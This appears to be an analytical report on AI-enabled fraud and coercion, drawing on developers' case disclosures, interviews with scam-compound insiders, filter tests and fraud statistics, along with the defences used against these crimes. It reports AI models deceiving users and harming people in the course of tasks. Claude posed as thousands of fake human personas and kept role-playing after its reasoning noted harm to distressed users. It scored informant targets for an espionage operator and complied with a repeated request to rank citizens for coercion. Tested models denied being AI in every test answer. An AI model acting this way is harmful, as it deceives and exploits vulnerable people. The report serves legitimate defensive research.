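The largest fraud in Anthropic's 2026 cases needed little planning by AI. A studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real users. It handled roughly 2.36 million messages, or about 94 for each user.

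About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio hired as gig workers. They made the apps seem genuine by making live video calls and following users on social media, which Claude couldn't do. A smaller model offered each worker three possible replies, and the worker tapped one.

The studio had made the main decisions in advance. Its instructions set a fixed sequence of stages for every conversation and required the AI personas to deflect requests for photos or calls. Users had a limited quota of messages and matches, and paid for more with coins they bought in the app. Because the app charged a user whenever his quota ran out, Claude only had to keep him talking, and nobody had to judge how much he could afford or when he trusted a persona enough to pay.

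Unlike a romance-baiting syndicate, the studio chose a business model that barely needed specialists to handle the money. Cheap labour probably made that choice possible. At one message a minute, 2.36 million messages would take about 490 people two 40-hour weeks, and few criminals would pay that many workers to chat with people who spend a little at a time.

The studio's software also tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine. A good planner could do a lot with that information, but Anthropic doesn't say what the studio did with it or how much money the apps made.

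### What scam compounds use AI for

Of the scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed, 34 spoke to them after late 2024, when the researchers began asking about AI. All 34 said that ChatGPT was part of their daily operations. Workers used it for three main tasks:

- making a rough message sound more fluent, or more like the persona's social class
- translating, which opened up victims who spoke languages such as Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese
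- drafting a reply from the conversation so far.

They also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls. A minority of compounds had begun trying AI-written opening messages, shared collections of successful prompts, and tools that let one worker answer several victims at once. No one described an AI that ran the whole trust-building stage, and senior specialists still extracted the money.

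Drafting replies comes closest to planning, because a suggested reply may change the subject or determine how the worker answers a doubt. But the worker already had a playbook for that. Translation probably helped more, since a worker without AI could hardly keep up a romance for weeks in a language he didn't speak. The interviews ended in 2025, so compounds may well have taken their use of AI further since.

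Two cases from Cambodia in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) show more of the decisions. In the first, scammers lured Indonesian men with adverts for a dating service, aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men and sent them to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT took over. The staff asked for increasingly large payments, and finally for a large one that they called the "kill".

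ChatGPT wrote the scammers daily reports that listed each target with a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take at the end. OpenAI says the scammers calculated these values themselves, so ChatGPT recorded the demands rather than setting them, which is the same clerical work as tidying up the swindler's table. The scammers also chose whom to reach, and OpenAI thinks the targeted adverts did much to draw people in.

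In the other case, scammers posed as law firms that could recover money people had lost to fraud. Targeting these people was shrewd, since they had paid a swindler before and badly wanted their money back, but the trick is old and needs no AI. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate, and sometimes to forge documents such as lawyers' membership cards.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network probably based in or around Poipet, on Cambodia's border with Thailand. OpenAI had banned the network's accounts earlier that year after a tip from WhatsApp. The scammers ran romance, investment and gambling frauds, and also coerced people by posing as police and demanding fines for serious crimes. ChatGPT helped them invent personas, translate messages and forge passports and legal notices. It also helped them run the business, including with job adverts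 and records of what workers owed.

The network moved between types of scam and often combined them, which may have taken some planning skill. OpenAI describes this as the scammers' own opportunism and doesn't attribute it to ChatGPT. The scammers' messages suggested they had dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

The clearest sign of a gain over the baseline comes from a different fraud, in which North Korean workers use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign technology companies. Their wages help fund the country's weapons programmes. Anthropic found that the workers it investigated seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet they held engineering jobs. North Korea used to spend years training people for this work. AI let it use people who would otherwise have failed the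 interview, but they followed the same plan as earlier workers.

### Recruiting informants in Syria

The Anthropic case closest to strategic planning against people was an attempt at espionage. An operator aligned with the Chinese government wanted information about armed Uyghurs who had recently joined the new Syrian army. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, and the Chinese government regards these fighters as terrorists. The operator tried to recruit people in Syria who might have access to the fighters, and offered some of those people money for reports.

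The operator began with messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, which he had collected without Claude. Claude turned them into profiles and identified people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It also scored candidates on how approachable they were. He was particularly interested in people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could pressure. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone pressured those relatives.

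Claude then helped plan a recruitment effort lasting several days. It drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and played an expert who checked whether the deception would convince its target. Once the conversations began, it translated the replies and advised the operator how to continue.

So Claude helped choose the targets, the approach and the timing. The operator set the overall aim and, as far as the account shows, sent the messages himself. Unlike the personas on the dating apps, Claude adapted its advice to what a particular person had just said. A romance-baiting specialist does much the same when a victim hesitates.

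It is harder to judge how much Claude added. The operator knew no Arabic, so without AI he would have needed a translator, and probably someone with experience of recruiting informants. An intelligence service employs both, but a contractor might have neither, and Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that he was a contractor. Claude may therefore have replaced a specialist without being better than one. The operator's lack of Arabic also makes it hard to separate Claude's planning from its translation. Someone who can't read a reply has to trust the model's account of its tone, and may decide what to do next based on that account.

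We also don't know whether anyone agreed to become an informant. Claude refused several of the operator's requests, including those for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale.

In another Chinese case, which involved coercion more directly, a student at a police academy had Claude name ten private citizens for what the authorities call "control". Claude sorted them by the kind of pressure to apply: stopping them from filing complaints with the government, summoning them for questioning, or watching them closely. It had refused an earlier request but complied when the student asked again. Deciding whom to coerce and how is planning, and a mistake could seriously harm an innocent person. But the police already had the power to take these measures and had their own categories for them, so Claude may have done little more than speed up the work.

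### The cases side by side

In the table, "not attributed to AI" means that the published account doesn't give the AI a part in the decision.

| Case | Who chose the targets | Who chose the approach | Who set the demand and timing | What AI carried out | Likely gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | agent's scans, under the offender's rules | offender chose the crime, Claude much of the detail | Claude worked out the amounts | break-ins, analysis, ransom notes | large for one person, doubtful for an experienced gang |
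| ShinyHunters-linked extortion, 2026 | offenders, helped by automated searches | offenders set goals, agents chose technical steps | not attributed to AI | most of the hacking | speed and scale |
| Lone card thieves, autumn 2026 | not attributed to AI | agents chose many technical steps | no demand to set | most of the hacking | cheaper hacking |
| Dating apps, 2026 | studio | studio, in fixed stages | app charged automatically | most conversations | labour of hundreds of people |
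| Scam compounds, 2024–25 | workers and managers | playbooks | senior specialists | translation, polishing, draft replies | more languages, faster work |
| Indonesian dating scam, 2026 | scammers, through adverts | scammers | scammers | chatbot, messages, reports | labour and language |
| Poipet scams, 2026 | not attributed to AI | scammers | not attributed to AI | personas, translation, forgeries | labour, language and forgery |
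| Recruitment in Syria, 2026 | operator chose the group, Claude scored individuals | operator and Claude | operator set the aim, Claude advised on each reply | profiling, drafting, translation | large for someone without Arabic, unknown for a trained recruiter |

AI clearly helped plan against particular victims in only two of these cases, the 2025 extortion and the recruitment in Syria. We don't know whether the plan worked in either case.

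### Why the published cases are a skewed sample

AI planning is probably less common in AI-enabled crime as a whole than two cases out of eight would suggest. Anthropic says that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. A scammer who uses a chatbot to correct his spelling is unlikely to appear among them.

Other gaps in the evidence have the opposite effect. Some offenders spread their work over several companies' models, so no developer sees all of it. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for images and for the gig workers' replies. Offenders who run open-weight models themselves don't appear in these reports.

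Planning advice may also be harder to spot than other help. A request for a forged passport is suspicious in itself, but any salesperson might ask how to persuade a hesitant customer. Even the dating apps' instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and Anthropic says nobody could have seen the deception from a single conversation. Developers may therefore miss much of the strategic advice their models give to criminals.

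AI developers see mostly the scammer's side of the crime. OpenAI warns that its main evidence about scams is what the scammers typed. Scam workers with quotas to meet have a reason to exaggerate their results, and developers can't check the claims against victims' bank accounts.

Security companies have a different problem, because they often learn about careless offenders. SOCRadar found its case through a server the attacker had left exposed. Offenders who protect their servers may also plan their crimes better, and researchers are less likely to find them.

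The interviews with scam-compound insiders avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on any company's logs. But the researchers found many of their interviewees through charities and networks of survivors, and junior workers might not have known if their managers had started asking an AI how much to demand.

AI developers also have a commercial interest in showing that they catch criminals, and security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. This is a reason to be careful with judgements that outsiders can't check, though not a reason to think the cases are false. Anthropic says that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions" in the 2025 extortion, but the examples it published are simulated, and readers can't see the prompts that would show how much the offender had already decided.

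One well-documented case is enough to show that an offender can use AI in a certain way, but even a hundred published cases wouldn't show how often this happens unless we also knew how the publisher chose them.

### What the FBI's figure counts

Crime statistics don't depend on which cases a company finds interesting, so they should avoid this problem. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center put AI-related losses for 2025 at over $893 million, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in total losses that victims reported that year.

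The $893 million is the sum of losses in complaints that appeared to involve AI. It includes everything those victims lost, not just the extra amount that offenders took because they had AI. If a scammer used a cloned voice in a fraud that would have worked without it, the full loss still counts. Some complaints may mention AI only because a fake investment scheme claimed to use it for trading.

The figure also leaves a lot out, because many victims never report the crime and those who do often can't tell what software the offender used. A woman whose scammer used ChatGPT to translate every message, or to decide when to request the money, probably wouldn't know that AI was involved, so her loss would appear only in the $21 billion total.

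## Costs, bottlenecks and defences that limit the gain

Scam compounds had good reasons to automate by 2025. Most of their staff held scripted text conversations, and the syndicates employed software teams and AI specialists. But insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the main obstacle was price, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a commercial language model.

### Whether trafficked labour is still cheaper

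The insiders said this in late 2024 and 2025, so it needs checking against 2026 prices. Wages in compounds vary widely, and many trafficked workers earn very little. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Laos alleged trafficked victims forced to work up to 17 hours* describes a man who received the $1,200 salary his recruiters had promised. If that is a monthly wage, and a worker sends 500 messages a day for 26 days a month, wages come to about 9 cents a message.

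*Artificial Effort* (2026) measured the cost of using language models for the kind of task that people do for pay in online experiments. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview averaged 3 cents a task, and the two most accurate models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each cost less than 25 cents. If a reply to a victim cost as much as one of these tasks, a worker's monthly load of about 13,000 replies would cost about $390 with Flash Lite and up to $3,250 with the most accurate models.

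This comparison is rough because the model has to process the earlier conversation to write even a short reply, and the wage leaves out food, housing, guards and the cost of protection from local officials. Still, the insiders' claim is probably out of date for cheap models, though it may hold for the best ones.

Price was never much of an obstacle to AI planning, because a campaign involves far fewer decisions than messages. Consulting one of the best models once a day about one victim would cost a scammer at most $7.50 a month.

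### If AI did all the talking

In the 300-person division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of staff handled first contact and trust-building. If AI did all of that work, headcount could fall from 300 to 39. The number of completed thefts might not change at all, because it depends on the smallest of three quantities:

- how many victims are ready to invest
- how many of them the senior specialists can handle
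- how many victims' money the launderers can move.

Suppose the junior workers deliver 60 trusting victims a month, the most the specialists can handle. Each victim loses $40,000 on average, so the division takes $2.4 million a month, and its launderers can move up to $3 million.

AI then replaces the juniors and delivers 120 victims a month. The specialists can still handle only 60, so takings stay at $2.4 million. If the syndicate trains enough specialists for all 120, the launderers become the bottleneck. They can move money from only 75 victims a month, so thefts rise by only 25% although the supply of victims has doubled.

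Headcount is also a poor guide to cost. If each of the 261 juniors costs $1,200 a month and each of the 39 seniors $8,000, the juniors cost about $313,000 a month in total and the seniors $312,000. Cutting the juniors, who are 87% of the staff, therefore removes only half the payroll. Running the cheap model at $390 a month for each worker it replaces would cost about $102,000. If takings stayed the same, the division's profit would rise by about 12%.

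Better planning can help fraudsters collect more despite a bottleneck. Suppose half of the 120 victims would lose $20,000 each and the other half $60,000. Specialists who pick 60 at random would collect $2.4 million on average. If AI could identify the richer half exactly, they could collect $3.6 million, although the launderers could still move only $3 million of it. No one can select victims that accurately, but when conversations are cheap, it matters more which victims are passed to the specialists.

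### Moving the money

A language model can write to a victim for a few cents, but it can't provide a bank account to receive the stolen money. Criminals recruit people known as money mules to receive the money and pass it on. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, reports that the industry disrupted the activity of 12,438 mules in 2025. Criminals have to replace the mules they lose, however good their plans for deceiving victims.

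Established syndicates seem able to launder their proceeds. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. Laundering is therefore more likely to hold back newcomers, who have the most to gain from AI planning.

### Live video and physical presence

The studio behind the fake dating apps paid its gig workers per call to make the live video calls that Claude couldn't. This is cheap, but the workers may talk to the police, and the labour costs grow with the number of victims who want a call.

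Some coercion has to be done in person. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and came to their bank in April 2025 to withdraw another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. Bank staff called the police, who arrested both men in the van on suspicion of fraud. An AI could have advised the roofers how much to demand, but they would still have had to wait outside the bank themselves and risk arrest.

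### Reliable access to models

A scam that relies on an AI company's model can lose all its invented people in a day if the company bans its accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts of the dating-app studio, which had bought access through resellers.

A ban may not last. In an unrelated case involving biological research, an operator whom Anthropic had banned was back within days. But resellers are a risk to criminals too, because many secretly keep copies of their customers' conversations. Compound managers told workers not to use Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

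An offender who runs an open-weight model himself has no account to lose and no company reading his messages. Small models run on ordinary hardware. *Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) reports that one running on a single gaming graphics card produced about 70 tokens, or word fragments, a second, much faster than anyone types. More capable models need more expensive equipment and people who can maintain it. Losing access to a hosted model therefore hurts an offender most when his planning depends on the best model available.

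### Competence and the decisive stage

To benefit from good advice, an offender has to recognise it and act on it. The novice who used agents to break into 14 companies apparently never made any money from the break-ins. Skilled offenders can also make mistakes. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who searched 1.8 million apps for passwords left the address of his own server exposed. This limit protects people mainly from small operators, because a syndicate can hire specialists to make up for such weaknesses. It should also weaken as agents improve and need less supervision.

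Syndicates are also reluctant to let AI handle the final stage, taking the money, and this makes financial sense. Suppose a specialist's time costs $500 per victim, and a victim who pays loses $40,000. Replacing the specialist with a free AI is profitable only if the AI's success rate is less than 1.25 percentage points below the specialist's. For a rental swindler who collects £500 and values his time at £50 per enquirer, the AI could succeed almost 10 percentage points less often and still be worth using. Small frauds are therefore likely to be the first to hand this stage to AI.

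But a specialist can ask an AI what to do next and still deal with the victim himself. He keeps control and can ignore bad advice, so this reluctance is a much weaker barrier to AI planning than to full automation.

### Refusals and account bans

A refusal interferes with an offender's choice of approach only if the model can detect what he is planning. In one case of Iranian surveillance, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. It did much worse with the dating apps, where the instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and it stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, its reasoning identified the harm, including to users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but it continued the role-play.

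Asking a chat partner whether it is an AI offers little protection. Gressel and colleagues gave three leading models of the time a human persona and asked each model five versions of this question, 20 times per version. None of the 300 answers revealed that the model was an AI.

Bans and refusals still make fraud harder, and they may push an offender towards a weaker model. Neither Anthropic nor Gressel and colleagues measured how many frauds bans and refusals prevent.

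### Detecting a scam across a whole conversation

A romance-baiting scam consists mostly of friendly messages that would be harmless in another setting. To test whether automatic filters could recognise these scams, Gressel and colleagues had a language model write 250 conversations, each covering seven days of first contact and trust-building. They ran these through three common content filters, along with shorter scams and ordinary chats. The table shows how many conversations each filter flagged.

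| Filter | Tax scams | Overpayment scams | Romance-baiting | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 97.6% | 75.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0% | 0% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Google's Perspective | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |

None of the three filters correctly identified a romance-baiting scam. The 18.8% does not show partial success, because every flag on a romance-baiting conversation was a false alarm. In one, the filter mistook affectionate teasing for harassment. Each conversation had at least 210 turns, which gave a filter many chances to make a mistake like that.

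The test put the filters at a disadvantage because OpenAI's and Google's are designed to catch abusive language, not fraud, and the conversations stopped before anyone asked for money. Llama Guard's results show that a filter can catch scams that use threats or obvious payment tricks. For slower scams, Gressel and colleagues suggest, but didn't build or test, software that follows the whole conversation and looks for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments.

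Such software could look for the story that scam messages share. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) studied scam messages that people had posted on Reddit and found that over 95% were alike in meaning but not in sentence structure. Language models can easily reword a message, so filters that look for familiar phrases will probably become less effective. The underlying story is harder for a scammer to drop, because he eventually has to bring up money.

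### Payment delays and reimbursement

Banks can interfere with the timing and size of a criminal's demand, even if they never see the conversation with the victim. A bank that holds a payment gives the victim time to reconsider, and a phone call from its staff may be the first outside opinion she has heard. In Britain, staff in bank branches and post offices can also call the police when they suspect someone is pressuring a customer. UK Finance says they made 12,034 such calls in 2025 and saved customers £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call.

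The best evidence on a wider policy comes from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the offender persuades the victim to send the money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most of these victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that received the money pays half, which gives it a reason to look for money mules among its customers.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, found that losses in the rule's first year were about 21% lower than in 2023, or £73 million a year. Before the rule took effect, some banks received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as others, relative to their total payments. The five banks with the highest rates cut them by 52–94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by 23% at most, which suggests that the rule contributed. But the rule applied to every bank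 at once, so Frontier Economics couldn't separate its effect from other changes.

Seers (2026) seemed to contradict this in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*, which reported that APP losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Much of the difference arises because UK Finance counts a loss when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the scam happens. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months to report it, so many claims from 2025 probably concern scams that began before the rule.

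For the same reason, the evaluation can't yet show whether the rule reduces long scams, where planning should matter most. The claims data are not encouraging, with losses in 2025 up 23% for romance fraud and 40% for investment fraud (Financial Planning Today, *Crooks steal £1.3bn through payment fraud*, 2026).

Some offenders may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from APP scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics thinks the rule caused some of this shift but couldn't say how much.

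Reimbursing victims does not take the money back from the offender. The PSR (2026), Britain's payments regulator, says victims recovered 88% of eligible losses in the first 18 months. But the banks that sent the money got back only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, so criminals kept most of what they took. The reimbursement rule reduces fraud only by giving banks a reason to block fraudulent payments.

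### Platform checks and raids

Platforms can make it harder for offenders to reach the victims they choose by blocking their adverts and profiles. UK Finance says 66% of APP fraud begins online. When it shared its members' intelligence with one large platform, detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%. UK Finance doesn't say how many adverts the platform still missed, or whether fewer people lost money. It represents banks, which want technology companies to share the cost of fraud.

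Police raids target labour and premises. In April 2026 Thailand's military showed journalists a compound of about 197 acres on the Cambodian border. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (Wu, 2026) reports that about 10,000 people had worked there. Closing a site of that size must disrupt many scam conversations at once, and it may free people the syndicate is holding. No one seems to have measured how far losses fall afterwards. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected compounds in four countries, so a syndicate that loses one may have others.

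Raids on scam compounds could also speed up automation, because software that does the same work is easier to hide and needs no dormitories or guards. Launderers and senior specialists would still be worth arresting, because a syndicate can't replace them as easily as compound workers.

### AI that wastes scammers' time

Some defenders use AI to pose as victims, aiming to waste scammers' time and gather information for the authorities, such as which accounts the scammers use. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes a likely arms race in which scammers use AI to screen out decoys and defenders build decoys that can pass the screening.

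Decoys make it harder to choose whom to pursue. In Herley's terms, they add false positives that look like excellent prospects. If an AI handles first contact for a few cents a message, a decoy costs the scammer almost nothing unless it reaches a specialist. In the example division, if a quarter of the 60 people the specialists handled each month were decoys, takings would fall from $2.4 million to $1.8 million.

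Xing and colleagues tried to make the scammer's AI waste tokens instead. Their system, TokenTrap, gives it harmless but endless work, such as a mathematical problem whose answer it must keep criticising and rewriting. Over 50 rounds, one version made the model use 1.33 million tokens, about 2,500 times as many as a single ordinary reply.

Most of that increase came from the length of the conversation. Simply asking the model to continue for 50 rounds used 1.31 million tokens. At $1 per million tokens, either method would cost a scammer about $1.30. Xing and colleagues tested one small model on their own computer and acknowledge they haven't shown that TokenTrap makes real scams less successful.

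### Whether defenders gain as much from better planning

A victim usually deals with one offender and has nothing to compare him with, but her bank may have seen hundreds of similar cases. If 20 people are about to send money to the same mule account, a bank that acts on the first three reports can protect the other 17, even if the scammer has planned every conversation perfectly.

AI can help defenders use this experience. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers working with the Korean National Police assembled 185,300 scam cases and trained small language models to do nine jobs, including recognising a scam call and summarising a victim's emergency report. These models beat GPT-4o and Gemini by about 10% on average, although they still performed poorly on legal analysis and long reports. Few offenders could assemble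 such a varied collection of cases.

Defenders struggle to pick out fraudulent payments from honest ones, much as scammers struggle to find viable victims. Frontier Economics estimates that about £116 of every £1 million sent through Britain's main instant-payment system goes to APP scams. Suppose a bank's software catches 80% of this money and wrongly holds 1% of the rest. For every £1 million sent, it stops about £93 of fraud and delays about £10,000 of honest payments. Customers would soon object, so the bank has to decide carefully whom to delay, warn or phone, and better planning would help with each of these decisions.

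Freezing an account helps less if the money has already gone. Kim and colleagues note that criminals often empty accounts first, because victims, police and banks take time to coordinate. A syndicate can also change its methods without consulting its rivals or a regulator, whereas British banks told Frontier Economics that efforts to require real-time data sharing had stalled and that small banks doubted it was worth the cost.

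Banks are already good at stopping fraud that doesn't rely on persuading the customer. UK Finance says they blocked 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal through unauthorised payments in 2025. It gives no equivalent figure for scams in which the customer makes the payment, and losses from romance, investment and purchase scams reached record highs that year.

Better AI planning probably helps defenders at least as much as offenders once a payment reaches a bank, if the bank can act in time. In the weeks before that, the offender probably gains more, because he can ask an AI how to answer each of the victim's doubts, while she may not yet suspect that she needs advice.
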